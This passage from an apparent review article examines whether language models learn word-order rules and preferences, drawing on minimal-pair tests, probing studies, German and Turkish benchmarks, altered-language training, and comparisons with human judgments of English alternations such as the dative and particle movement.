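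The usual measure of separation is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from their English datasets and tried raw log probability and four corrections for length or word frequency. No score exceeded an AUC of 0.75. Mean log probability and SLOR did best, although raw log probability had worked best for pairs. Correcting for length helps more here because unpaired sentences differ far more in length than paired ones.

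On the paired sentences, the same models gave the grammatical version the higher probability about 80% of the time. This supports the use of pairs but leaves about a fifth of the items unexplained. With perfectly matched messages and accurate probabilities, the grammatical version should always be more probable. When it isn't, the messages may not have matched, the label may have been wrong, or the model may not have learned the rule. The framework provides no way to tell which, so a defender of the models can always blame the item. The tests also pooled all kinds of grammatical violation, so it remains unclear how well the framework fits word order in particular.

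### Should there be a threshold?

Critics had objected to pairs altogether even before the framework appeared. The dispute began when Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked several models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical and concluded that the models could not tell. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, wrote a matched counterpart for each sentence and compared the probabilities of the two instead. By this measure, two versions of GPT-3 scored at or near 100% on every construction except sentences nested inside other sentences, where people had scored only 47.1%. The difference in surprisal between the sentences in a pair also predicted how many people had accepted a sentence, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models generalise about grammar much as people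 do.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that this compared two different tasks, because people had judged one sentence at a time while the models chose between two. They argued that whether a sentence breaks a rule does not depend on any other sentence, and that people can decide without seeing a second version. If surprisal carries information about grammaticality, most grammatical sentences should fall below some threshold and most ungrammatical ones above it. They looked for the best threshold in the same data, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Even the best threshold put only 60% of the sentences on the correct side for one model and 58% for the other, almost exactly the accuracy the models had achieved when asked directly.

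The finding is sound, and the later AUC results agree with it. The objection is also reasonable when applied to the phrase "human-like", because showing that models match people at judging sentences requires a test in which both judge them in the same way. Hu and colleagues reply that a test should suit whatever it examines, and that nobody would measure a squirrel's intelligence with a Rubik's cube. That is a fair reason to use probabilities to study what models have learned, but it doesn't make the comparison with people equal.

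The lack of a probability threshold separating grammatical from ungrammatical strings does not show that a model lacks knowledge of grammar. The writer in the framework is defined as knowing the grammar and breaks it only by accident, yet no threshold separates that writer's sentences either. The raw probabilities of all strings add up to one, so at most a billion strings can have a probability above one in a billion. Because English has no longest sentence, infinitely many grammatical sentences must fall below any threshold above zero. Unless a model gives every ungrammatical string a probability of zero, some of those strings will be more probable than some grammatical sentences.

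This reply shows that we should expect overlapping probabilities even from a model that has learned the grammar, so the overlap is not evidence against the models. The reply does not show that they have learned the grammar, though, because a model that has only learned which words tend to follow each other would also produce overlap and would still give the grammatical sentence the higher probability in many pairs.

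### Other reasons for surprise

Some of the same critics have since applied the objection to word order. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) took 50 ordinary sentences, such as *John was craving a glass of cold water*, and changed the ending in four ways. *Cold beer* was less frequent, *cold tears* was an odd thing to crave, *cold laptops* made no sense after *a glass of*, and *water cold* had the wrong order. They expected that if probability tracks grammar, the wrong order should increase surprisal the most.

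The wrong word order raised surprisal less than the nonsensical ending in all eight models, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The difference ranged from 2.3 to 4.7 units. In seven models, the effect of the wrong order did not differ significantly from that of the merely odd ending, and in the eighth the odd ending raised surprisal more. All three faulty endings raised surprisal much more than *cold beer* did.

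They compare the situation to judging a dish by the diner's face. Too much salt makes people grimace, but so does too much oregano, so a grimace doesn't show that the dish is too salty. This point is correct but limited, and it is consistent with the framework. Replacing *water* with *laptops* changes the message, and an improbable message can lower a sentence's probability by any amount. Nothing in the framework implies that a grammatical error must lower the probability more than an absurd idea does.

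A minimal-pair test, however, starts with a known fault and uses the margin to find out whether the model is sensitive to it. The researcher already knows from speakers that *a glass of water cold* is wrong. If the model repeatedly gives the wrong version a lower probability in pairs that differ only in word order, the order is the likely reason. The experiment shows that we can't infer from a margin what kind of fault caused it. But the models did respond to order, since they gave the reversed sentences much higher surprisal even though the words were the same.

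The cause of that sensitivity is unclear. The experimenters chose frequent phrases such as *cold water* for their baseline, so the models may have responded to the absence of a familiar phrase rather than to a broken rule. The penalty for the wrong order may also have been unusually small, for two reasons. In the example, *water* is a very likely word after *a glass of*, so the reversed order becomes unlikely only at *cold*. Leivada and colleagues also point out that their models had learned from several languages, and that Spanish and other Romance languages normally put the adjective after the noun. They caution that they tested only one kind of grammatical violation.

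### A boundary inside the model

A model computes its probabilities from internal states, which are long lists of numbers. These states could contain information about grammar even if the final probability mixes it with other information. Two studies from 2026 looked for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that labels a sentence based on a weighted sum of those numbers.

Wang and colleagues trained their probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and on copies that a program had damaged by inserting words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They applied it to standard English test sets it had not seen, using six base models with one to nine billion parameters. The probe separated unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences better than probability did. It was worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as one would hope of a measure of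 grammar. Its scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with log probability (0.09 to 0.47). The English probe also helped in other languages. For Gemma-2-9B, the AUC on Swedish sentences rose from 0.66 with probabilities to 0.83 with the probe. On Dutch minimal pairs, though, probability was more accurate for every model tested.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) provides a harder test of whether such a probe only measures probability. Li and Kim fitted probes on a deliberately misleading sample, in which the grammatical sentences were among the least probable and the ungrammatical ones among the most probable. A probe that relied on probability should have failed on new sentences, but across 25 models, average accuracy never fell by more than 3.2 percentage points.

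The separation is far from perfect. When Li and Kim fitted a probe on examples from the linguistics literature and tested it on the 67 BLiMP paradigms, it worked on 94% of them for the best model but only 13% for the smallest. With a fixed boundary, the probes were generally less accurate than a comparison of probabilities within pairs. Some probes for grammar also responded to plausibility or similar properties. Still, the results weaken the most important part of the threshold objection, because many models do contain something like the boundary that the critics asked for, although not in the models' probabilities. However, a probe can't show that the model uses this information when it predicts the next word.

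### When both orders are grammatical

The rule that each message has one grammatical wording seems plainly false for word order, since *Sam gave presents to the children* and *Sam gave the children presents* describe the same event. Hu and colleagues mention this pair and address it by defining a message to include both the meaning and the choice of how to word it, so the two sentences count as two messages.

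This changes what the margin measures. Neither sentence contains an error, so the error term disappears and the margin is just the difference between the log probabilities of the two messages. The probability of each message is the probability of the meaning multiplied by the probability that a writer with this meaning in mind chooses this wording. If the meaning really is the same, it cancels, which leaves

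margin ≈ log P(first order | meaning) − log P(second order | meaning)

If writers put the children first in 80% of such cases, the margin should be the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.4. The margin is then an estimate of how strongly writers prefer one order.

The size of the margin doesn't distinguish errors from preferences, because a rare but grammatical choice can have the same margin as a common mistake, or a larger one. In the invented example above, a grammatical error produced a margin of 8.5. A grammatical order that writers choose only once in 10,000 times would produce a margin of 9.2. A researcher who doesn't already know whether an order is ungrammatical can't find out from the model's probabilities and has to ask speakers.

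The two sentences must also mean the same thing for the margin to reflect even a preference between word orders. *Only Tim saw the cat* and *Tim saw only the cat* are both grammatical, but they make different claims, so the margin between them depends partly on which claim people have more reason to make.

Speakers' judgments do not always decide whether a sentence is grammatical either. One of the 80 sentences in the dispute over thresholds was *Gary still perhaps drives to work*. The original study labelled it ungrammatical because of the order of the two adverbs, but 43% of the participants accepted it. A model that gives *perhaps still* a higher probability than *still perhaps* agrees with the label. The difference in probability reflects a grammatical error for speakers who reject *still perhaps*, but only a preference for those who accept it.

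## Do models learn the word orders that a grammar requires?

English writers almost never write *fluffy two dogs*, so the phrase is a clear example of a wrong order. But its rarity also makes the test easy to pass, because training lowers the probability of anything that rarely occurs in the text. A model that assigns a higher probability to *two fluffy dogs* may therefore have learned a rule, or only that the other order is rare.

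The test is more informative when frequency is a poor guide to whether a word order is grammatical. This happens in languages that permit orders speakers hardly ever use, and in sentences where a forbidden order is made up of familiar word sequences. Researchers can also change the required order themselves and train a new model on the altered text.

### Case marking and free order in German

In the German clause *dass der Soldat dem Offizier einen Brief schreibt* ("that the soldier writes the officer a letter"), the articles show who does what. *Der* marks the nominative case of the subject, *dem* the dative of the recipient and *einen* the accusative of the object. The three phrases can therefore appear in any of six orders before the verb without changing who writes to whom, although some orders sound much odder than others. *Neural language modeling of free word order argument structure*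 (Rochereau, Sagot and Dupoux, 2019) tested whether models keep track of the cases regardless of the order.

Ordinary minimal pairs did not suit this purpose because a clause with six permitted orders has no single correct version, and the error the researchers were looking for, two phrases in the same case, belongs to the clause as a whole. They therefore built two sets of sentences from each of 50 originals. The acceptable set had 36 sentences, combining the six orders with six ways of distributing the cases among the nouns, so in some versions the officer writes to the soldier. The unacceptable set had 108 sentences, each of which used one case twice and left another out. For example, *dass der Soldat der Offizier einen Brief schreibt* has two subjects and no recipient. No reordering could repair these clauses, so the experiment tested whether models still detect a case error when the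 order is unusual, not whether they reject a forbidden order.

Rochereau and colleagues compared each acceptable sentence with the six unacceptable ones closest to it and computed the AUC, which here is the share of the six that score lower than the acceptable sentence. They tested an LSTM, two masked models (BERT and the smaller DistilBERT) and counts of words and word pairs. People proficient in German rated the same sentences one at a time.

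| | All orders | Nominative, accusative, dative | Accusative, dative, nominative | Errors with two nominatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Word-pair counts | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| DistilBERT | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| BERT | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The LSTM did about as well as people when the nominative came first. When the accusative came first, it gave most of the faulty sentences a higher probability than the correct one. It also tended to favour sentences with two nominatives, which Rochereau and colleagues attribute to how often each case occurs. In German Wikipedia, they counted twice as many nominative phrases as accusative ones, and eight times as many accusatives as datives, so changing a dative into a nominative replaces a rare form with a common one.

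BERT scored at least 0.78 in every order, including some that were probably very rare in its training text. This is better evidence that it learned a general regularity than a correct choice on *two fluffy dogs*, because the correct sentences in those rare orders were also unusual. But BERT had an advantage over the LSTM because it was trained on more text and, as a masked model, could use the words on both sides of each article when computing a probability.

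BERT scored higher than people, but this does not mean that it knows German better. Many of the sentences counted as acceptable described something implausible, such as a letter writing to a soldier, or used an order that German speakers barely accept. People scored 0.99 on plausible sentences in the order nominative, dative, accusative. Rochereau and colleagues suspect that BERT overgeneralises, accepting sentences that follow the rules of grammar but that hardly anyone would use.

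### Turkish

Turkish also marks case and allows all six orders of subject, object and verb, which differ in emphasis. In *TurBLiMP*, Başar, Padovani and colleagues (2025) wrote minimal pairs for 16 grammatical phenomena and tested 13 models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one group of pairs, they put the wrong case ending on an object and repeated each pair in all six orders, much as in the German experiment.

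The average margin was positive in every order but varied considerably. For sentences with one object, the multilingual model EuroLLM had an average margin of 5.24 in the usual order, subject–object–verb, and only 2.42 in verb–subject–object. Native speakers' ratings of the correct and faulty sentences differed by 1.98 standardised units in the usual order and by 1.68 in verb–subject–object, a much smaller drop. The models also had large margins for object–verb–subject, which is the second most common order in a collection of written Turkish, at 22.4%, but accounts for only 13% of a corpus of speech. The models seem to have learned which orders are common in written Turkish, along with its case system.

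Two of the 16 phenomena test required orders directly. The first concerns sentences such as "I know that Hasan wrote the article". In Turkish, the object has to come before the verb of the embedded clause, so the literal order is "Hasan article wrote I-know", not "Hasan wrote article I-know". Two small models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes of text chose correctly in 74.1% and 86.6% of the pairs, respectively. All the other models scored above 98%.

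The second test is about leaving out a repeated verb. Turkish speakers can say the equivalent of "jacket Pelin and trousers Cem chose", where *chose* serves both halves, but only if both halves have the same order. "Jacket Pelin and Cem trousers chose" is wrong. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 14.9% to 87.5%, and five of the thirteen models did worse than guessing. Native speakers distinguished the two versions almost as clearly as in the first test, with rating differences of 1.36 and 1.54, so the items are not much harder.

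Başar and colleagues conclude that the models have no general difficulty with order, but do not explain the failure. Their example suggests a reason. The wrong version ends in "Cem trousers chose", which is the most common order in Turkish, so a reader can spot the mistake only by comparing it with the first half. If most items are built this way, a model that has learned the usual order but does not compare the two halves will systematically choose the wrong version. More training text could then lower its score. The results for one series of Turkish-only models fit this explanation, falling from 68.0% with 100 megabytes of text to 14.9% with 1,000. BERTurk, a masked model that reads in both directions, did best.

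Differences in wording cannot explain the failure, because both versions contain the same words with the same endings. This matters particularly for the Turkish pairs, since Başar and Bisazza (2026) found that an uneven distribution of word endings across a benchmark's pairs may significantly affect its results.

The two tests together show that a high score on a required order can be weak evidence that a model has learned the rule. Almost every model succeeds when the forbidden sequence is unfamiliar, but many fail when it contains a very familiar one, although speakers reject both. A model that scores 98% on embedded clauses may therefore have learned a rule about such clauses, or it may have learned which sequences are common in Turkish.

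Few other benchmarks could settle this for more languages. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 languages but tests only subject-verb agreement. *TatBLiMP* (2026) extends the design of the Turkish benchmark to Tatar, a related language.

### Models trained on altered languages

The order of words in one kind of phrase tends to correlate with their order in others. In languages that put the verb before its object, such as English, words like *in* usually come before their nouns, while in languages that put the object first, such as Japanese, the corresponding words usually follow their nouns. The linguist Joseph Greenberg described many such regularities in 1963, and they hold across most but not all languages.

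Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, tested whether models have more trouble with languages that break these regularities. They took 100 million words of English Wikipedia and the same amount of Japanese, and changed one word order at a time. One version of English has *the house in* instead of *in the house*. The other changes swapped verbs with their objects, auxiliaries with main verbs, nouns with their possessors, and forms of *be* with what follows them. A parser identified the grammatical relations in each sentence, and a program swapped the phrases.

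This produced ten altered languages, five from each original. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 and a masked model from scratch on each, with three runs per model. For comparison, they trained the same models on text in the original order, with punctuation and capital letters removed as in the altered versions.

They first measured perplexity on new text, testing each model on the language it had learned. Perplexity was significantly higher in six of the ten altered languages: all five based on English and the Japanese version with verbs and objects swapped. The differences were small. Early in training, the altered Japanese versions even had lower perplexity, though GPT-2's results later reversed.

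They then took new sentences containing at least one affected phrase and gave the models each sentence in both orders. For a model trained on the altered English, *the house in* was correct. Every altered-language model chose the order it was trained on far more often than chance, but the models trained on the original order were significantly more accurate in all ten comparisons.

The significance tests pooled scores from all 12 passes through the training data. They show that models learned the original languages better over training as a whole, but not that a gap remained at the end, and in some cases the final accuracies were almost the same. Scores from successive passes of the same run are also strongly correlated, so pooling them makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

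Errors in the altered text are another possible cause of the gap. When Xu and colleagues checked samples by hand, they found that the program made around 80% of swaps correctly for most types of change, but only 59% for *be* in English. For example, in a sentence about a man who was active in a student organisation, the program should have moved *was* to the end but put it right after *active*. Such mistakes make the altered order less consistent and so harder to learn, regardless of how common that order is among the world's languages.

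It is clearer that the altered-language models succeed than how large their disadvantage is. Neither type of model is limited to prepositions. If the training text puts *in* after its noun, the model comes to favour that order in sentences it has not seen. However, those sentences can repeat phrases from the training text, so the model may have memorised phrases instead of learning a rule. Testing for a rule requires keeping the relevant phrases out of training, as other researchers have done with noun phrases that contain several modifiers.

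### Why corpus perplexity is a different test

For four of the altered languages, the minimal-pair test found a significant difference and corpus perplexity did not, although both are calculated from the same token probabilities. Corpus perplexity averages over every token, and only a few tokens depend on the word order being tested. The corpus also rarely contains the wrong order, so corpus perplexity does not show how much probability the model assigns to it.

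Suppose one phrase in every 50 tokens has a required order. One model has learned that order perfectly. Another has learned everything else equally well but divides the probability of each such phrase evenly between the right order and the wrong one. It gives the right order half the probability that the first model does, which costs it ln 2, or about 0.69, once every 50 tokens. If the first model has a perplexity of 30, the second has

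30 × exp(0.69 ÷ 50) ≈ 30.4

The two models have almost the same perplexity, but the first gets every minimal pair right, while the second favors neither word order.

Perplexity can also mislead in the other direction, because comparing two languages means comparing two models on different texts, and one text may be more predictable. In a minimal pair, a single model scores two versions of the same sentence.

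Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, ran into this problem with Greenberg's Universal 20, which concerns the order of determiners, numerals, adjectives and nouns. These have 24 possible orders, some of which linguists have never found in any language. Yang and colleagues rewrote English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese text so that every noun phrase followed one fixed order, and trained GPT-2 on each version. They used five orders, two of them unattested, including one that gives phrases like *interesting three books the*.

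Perplexity did not distinguish the attested orders from the unattested ones. All the rewritten versions had lower perplexity than the original text, although the difference was significant only in English. Yang and colleagues attribute this to greater regularity, since the rewriting removed exceptions such as *a beautiful five days*, where the adjective precedes the numeral. Even text rewritten in English's usual order had slightly lower perplexity than ordinary English. When they instead put the words of each noun phrase in random order, perplexity rose.

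They therefore added a test with pairs, each consisting of an original sentence and its rewritten version. They called the result ΔGenScore:

ΔGenScore = pair accuracy of the model trained on original text − pair accuracy of the model trained on rewritten text

For each model, the word order it was trained on counts as correct. If the model trained on original text were correct on 95% of the pairs and the model trained on rewritten text on 90%, the score would be 0.05. A positive score means that the first model learned its order more reliably. A score of zero means only that the accuracies are equal, which would also happen if both models performed at chance.

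For the two unattested orders, the score was positive in all four languages, which perplexity had not shown. But in English and Chinese, the score was also positive for the three attested orders, so a positive score in those languages does not distinguish unattested orders from attested ones. It may partly reflect some general advantage of unaltered text. In Italian and Portuguese, the results for the attested orders were mixed.

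Comparing perplexity across natural languages is even harder. Yang and colleagues used translations of the same sentences and found higher perplexity for Russian, Turkish and Arabic than for English in which every group of three tokens had been shuffled. This is poor evidence that scrambled English has a more learnable grammar than Russian.

Much of the variation between languages in how easily models learn word order may come from vocabulary. The experiments in *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* shuffled the words of sentences in ten European languages to different degrees, applying the same rearrangement to all sentences of a given length. More irregular orders raised surprisal in every language. The increase did not differ significantly between free-order languages, such as Czech and Finnish, and fixed-order languages, such as English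 and French.

Vocabulary statistics, including the share of the text made up by the most frequent words, the length of words and sentences, and the number of distinct words, predicted surprisal much better. A statistical model fitted to nine languages used them to predict surprisal in the tenth, and it explained 97% of the variance across all the predictions. That figure includes the rise in surprisal that all the languages share as their words become more disordered. At a fixed degree of shuffling, the predictions explained 79% of the variance between languages on average, though the exact figure is uncertain with only ten languages.

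Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026), in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, compared 68 natural languages using models trained on one language each. They measured the number of bits a model needed to encode a translated text, divided by the number of characters in the English version. With 5 megabytes of training text, models needed about 2.13 bits per English character for both subject–verb–object and subject–object–verb languages. With 1,000 megabytes, they needed 1.32 bits for subject–verb–object languages and 1.45 for subject–object–verb languages.

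Arzt and colleagues attribute the advantage of English-like order in natural languages to the training data, probably including its quality, rather than to a preference for that order, because subject–verb–object was the hardest order for the same type of model in artificial languages without meaning, at the larger of two training sizes. The factors they could measure explained only part of the advantage. They also caution that such scores measure how well a model compresses text overall, and that the model's behaviour would be more direct evidence of a preference between word orders.

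## Do models share speakers' preferences when both orders are allowed?

In English, the order of subject and verb is fairly fixed, but the order of what follows the verb is freer. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (Tur, Kamath and Reddy, 2025) covers four alternations after the verb. In each, the grammar allows two orders with nearly the same meaning.

| Alternation | One order | The other order |
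|---|---|---|
| Heavy noun phrase shift | They announced a new book by a famous author on Thursday | They announced on Thursday a new book by a famous author |
| Particle movement | She looked up her question | She looked her question up |
| Dative alternation | He sent her a gift | He sent a gift to her |
| Two prepositional phrases | I went to the mall with my sister | I went with my sister to the mall |

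A noun phrase is a noun with the words that belong to it, such as *a new book by a famous author*. A particle is a small word, like *up* in *look up*, that forms a unit with the verb. Only the dative alternation changes the number of words, because one version adds *to* before the recipient.

When both orders are allowed, English speakers tend to put heavier phrases later, where a phrase's weight is its length or complexity. *They announced on Thursday a book* sounds wrong to most people, but it sounds better as the description of the book gets longer.

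### Why longer phrases tend to come later

One explanation is that memory is limited. A listener has to connect the verb with the main word of each phrase after it, which is harder when the words are farther apart. In *They announced a new book by a famous author on Thursday*, *book* is three words after the verb and *on* is eight words after it, for a total of eleven. In the shifted order, *on* is one word after the verb and *book* is five, for a total of six. If the object is only *a book*, the total is five in both orders, so shifting does not reduce it.

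Futrell and Levy (2018), in *Do RNNs learn human-like abstract word order preferences?*, consider this the most likely explanation. They note that Japanese speakers tend to do the reverse and put long phrases before short ones. Distance can explain that too, because Japanese verbs come last, and a long phrase right before the verb would separate the verb from everything earlier.

MacDonald (2013), in *How language production shapes language form and comprehension*, focuses on the speaker instead. People start talking before they have planned the whole sentence. If they begin with whatever comes to mind most easily, they gain time to plan the rest. Short phrases, common words and things just mentioned are usually easier. MacDonald calls this bias "Easy First" and also finds it outside language, where people and animals that have to visit several places usually start with the nearest. The Japanese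 pattern is harder to explain this way, at least if short phrases are always the easy ones.

A language model could learn the same tendency without having either limitation, because its training text contains the word-order choices of people who have these limitations. A weight effect in a model is therefore evidence of what the model has learned from usage, but only weak evidence of why people have the preference.

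### Why "correct" is the wrong label

In *Is syntactic knowledge probabilistic?*, Bresnan (2007) gave 19 students passages from real conversations, each with two versions of a dative sentence. The students divided 100 points between the versions according to how natural they sounded. Their scores followed the probabilities from a statistical model trained on a corpus of speech, and they split the points most evenly where the model gave the two versions similar probabilities.

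On average, a student favoured the original speaker's version in about 76% of the items. Individual students ranged from 63% to 87%. If the speaker's choice were counted as the correct answer, even the best of these native speakers would have been wrong 13% of the time, so researchers shouldn't expect a language model to score 100% on a test that takes its answers from a corpus.

Bresnan also tested verbs such as *whisper*, which linguists had described as unacceptable in the double-object form (the one without *to*), although people do write things like *whispered me the price*. When the recipient was a pronoun, the students rated these sentences about as highly as sentences with a supposedly acceptable verb and a full noun as the recipient. So the double-object form may be improbable with verbs like *whisper* rather than ungrammatical.

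When both orders are acceptable, we can check whether the model's probabilities match how often people choose each one. Suppose writers use one order 60% of the time. The table shows how much of the two orders' combined probability each of three invented models gives to that order.

| Model | Share given to the commoner order | Margin | Distance from writers | Result by pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
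| A | 60% | 0.4 | 0 points | Win |
| B | 99% | 4.6 | 39 points | Win |
| C | 45% | −0.2 | 15 points | Loss |

Pair accuracy scores A and B equally and C lower, although C is much closer to the writers than B is. A correlation across many pairs is stricter, because the model has to prefer an order more strongly where people do. But a rank correlation compares only how two sets of scores order the items, so it would not change if every margin were ten times too large. Comparing the probabilities themselves would reveal that error.

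### Length and definiteness

Futrell and Levy compared two LSTMs with a 5-gram model and with acceptability ratings from English speakers. One LSTM was trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, and a smaller one was trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia.

For the dative alternation they wrote 16 items, half with verbs like *give* and half with verbs like *throw*. The recipient and the thing given could each be definite (*the woman*) or indefinite (*a woman*), and either short or extended by a relative clause such as *who was waiting patiently in the hallway*. They measured how much the margin changed between the short and long versions, which cancels any constant effect of the extra *to*.

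Both LSTMs shifted towards *gave the book to the woman* when the recipient was long and towards *gave the woman the book* when the description of the book was long, as did people's ratings. The 5-gram model also showed both effects, so part of the length preference must be detectable in short word sequences, but the effects were significantly weaker than in the larger LSTM.

The next table gives the effect, in bits, of a longer object in two other alternations. Each bit doubles the probability of the shifted order relative to the usual one, so an effect of 4 bits means that lengthening the object multiplied that ratio by 16. For particle movement, Futrell and Levy call the order with the particle first, as in *gave up the habit*, the shifted one.

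| Alternation | Items | Larger LSTM | Smaller LSTM | 5-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noun phrase shift | 40 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Particle movement | 32 | 16.9 | 7.8 | 4.1 |

In heavy noun phrase shift, both the people and the models preferred the unshifted order on average, even when the object was long, though long objects made this preference weaker.

The results for definiteness were less clear. A definite recipient shifted both LSTMs' preferences towards the double-object form, as the linguistic literature would predict, but had no significant effect on people's ratings of the same sentences. A much larger study, *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models* (Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues, 2020), suggests that the models had learned a real tendency. It collected 50,136 judgments from 1,011 people on 5,000 dative pairs and found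 that a definite recipient did favour the double-object form, but the effect was only about a quarter as large as that of length. Futrell and Levy could easily have missed an effect that small with 16 items and 55 raters.

Hawkins and colleagues had people use a slider to show how strongly they preferred one version over the other. The 200 verbs formed a continuum rather than two groups, one allowing both forms and one allowing only the form with *to*. When the researchers split the data in half, the two halves ranked the verbs almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.95, which is roughly the highest score a model could reach. The best model, GPT-2 Large, reached 0.73.

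The models also predicted which form speakers had used in recorded telephone conversations. The small and large versions of GPT-2 were both right about 93.5% of the time, so this task could not distinguish between them. The 5-gram model was right 80% of the time, but always guessing the double-object form would have done about as well, since 79% of the datives in the original data had that form.

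More recent base models come closer to people's verb preferences. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared 14 models with the judgments Hawkins and colleagues had collected for 80 of the verbs. The correlation rose from 0.61 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.83 for LLaMA-2 70B. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.73, because Guo and colleagues used a different type of correlation and chose verbs with strong, weak and no preferences, a spread that tends to raise a correlation. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) examines how models learn dative preferences, and the same question arises for adjective order.

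### Weight as a matter of degree

Futrell and Levy's phrases were either short or long, while Tur and colleagues varied weight in many steps to see whether the preference changes gradually. They generated 398,552 sentences from templates, about 98% of them for datives and pairs of prepositional phrases, and added 698 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with a lot of financial news. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.

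Relative weight here is the weight of the first phrase divided by the weight of the second. *With her grandmother* and *around the garden* have three words each, so the ratio is 1. If the second phrase had nine words, the ratio would be 1/3. When the ratio is well above 1, the heavier phrase comes first, and speakers should be more inclined to swap the two.

For datives and pairs of prepositional phrases, the margin in favour of the original order shrank as the ratio rose, until the models preferred the swapped order. Adding more weight after that made little difference. In heavy noun phrase shift, the margin also shrank but levelled off above zero, which agrees with Futrell and Levy's finding that the shifted order is never preferred on average.

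In particle movement, the margin fell sharply and then rose somewhat. Tur and colleagues take this to mean that, beyond some point, extra weight makes the models less likely to favor the shifted order. It is hard to be sure, because their definition of the unshifted order is inconsistent. The formula puts the object before the particle, but the example beside it, *She looked up her question*, puts the object after the particle.

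The study compared four measures of weight: the number of words, syllables, tokens and modifiers. It fitted a flexible statistical model to the margins using all four, then removed each in turn to see how much the fit worsened. In most cases, removing syllables worsened it most. For GPT-2 Medium on heavy noun phrase shift, the share of variance explained fell from 65.4% to 54.0% without syllables, but only to 62.9% without tokens. For datives, the number of words usually mattered most.

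This result is strange because the models receive tokens rather than sound. Tur and colleagues suggest that models may indirectly learn something about syllables, but say the evidence is not conclusive. Phrases with the same number of tokens often differ in syllable count, so the count may just help identify which words a phrase contains. This seems especially likely with template sentences, which reuse a limited set of words.

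### Comparing the margins with people's judgments

To compare the models with people, Tur and colleagues asked 126 native English speakers to judge 500 sentence pairs. Each person saw 25 pairs and rated on a seven-point scale which version sounded more natural, and by how much. The table shows the rank correlation between the pairs' average ratings and each model's margins. It leaves out two small models trained on a limited amount of text, neither of which had the highest correlation for any alternation.

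| Model | Heavy noun phrase shift | Particle movement | Dative | Two prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.410 | 0.212 | 0.651 | 0.371 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.440 | 0.125 | 0.565 | 0.395 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.342 | 0.213 | 0.505 | 0.361 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.390 | 0.295 | 0.541 | 0.579 |
| Llama-3 | 0.428 | 0.305 | 0.600 | 0.402 |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 0.386 | 0.293 | 0.511 | 0.222 |
| Mistral | 0.414 | 0.315 | 0.524 | 0.487 |
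| Mistral Instruct | 0.344 | 0.347 | 0.449 | 0.412 |
| OLMo | 0.509 | 0.430 | 0.494 | 0.513 |
| OLMo Instruct | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.478 | 0.263 |

The models share people's preferences to a moderate degree, most clearly for datives. The smallest GPT-2 has the highest dative correlation, and correlations don't consistently improve with size. This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' results, but they averaged several sentences for each verb, which removes much of the noise, and looked only at differences between verbs. Larger models may have learned better which order each verb tends to take without ranking individual sentences any better.

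Particle movement has the lowest correlations for most models. Insensitivity to length probably doesn't explain this, since particle movement had the largest length effects in Futrell and Levy's experiments. A model can respond strongly to length and still rank the pairs differently from people, for example because it also responds to particular verbs. Tur and colleagues do not identify a cause.

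The individual correlations are also fairly imprecise. If the 500 pairs were divided evenly, each correlation is based on at most 125 pairs and has a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.09. GPT-2 Medium's correlation of 0.125 for particle movement could therefore be due to chance. The published figures are absolute values, so readers cannot tell whether the weakest correlations run in the expected direction.

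Tur and colleagues give no estimate of how well one group of people would have predicted another, as there was for the 200 dative verbs. Each pair received only about six judgments on average, so even a perfect model would have scored below 1. They also dropped pairs whose ratings varied widely, which reduces noise but may have removed real disagreement between speakers that a full account of the preference would have to include.

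### Instruction-tuned models

Instruction-tuned models generally agreed less with people than their base models did. Tur and colleagues had expected them to agree more, because their training usually includes human feedback. In ten of the twelve comparisons in the table, the instruction-tuned model has the lower correlation. Both exceptions concern particle movement, and for OLMo the difference is only 0.001. The largest drops are for two prepositional phrases, where OLMo's correlation falls from 0.513 to 0.263. In most cases, weight also explained less of the variation in the instruction-tuned models' margins.

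Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the comparisons are not independent because they share sentences and models. Still, the pattern appears in three model families from different developers. Human feedback may be the wrong training for this purpose, because people who rate a chatbot's answers mostly care whether the answers are helpful and probably pay little attention to whether *with my sister* comes before *to the mall*.

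In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) showed one way later training can erase a graded preference. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train a small instruction-tuned Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Each event allowed two wordings, for example with or without an optional *that*, and either counted as a success. In some runs they also penalised length.

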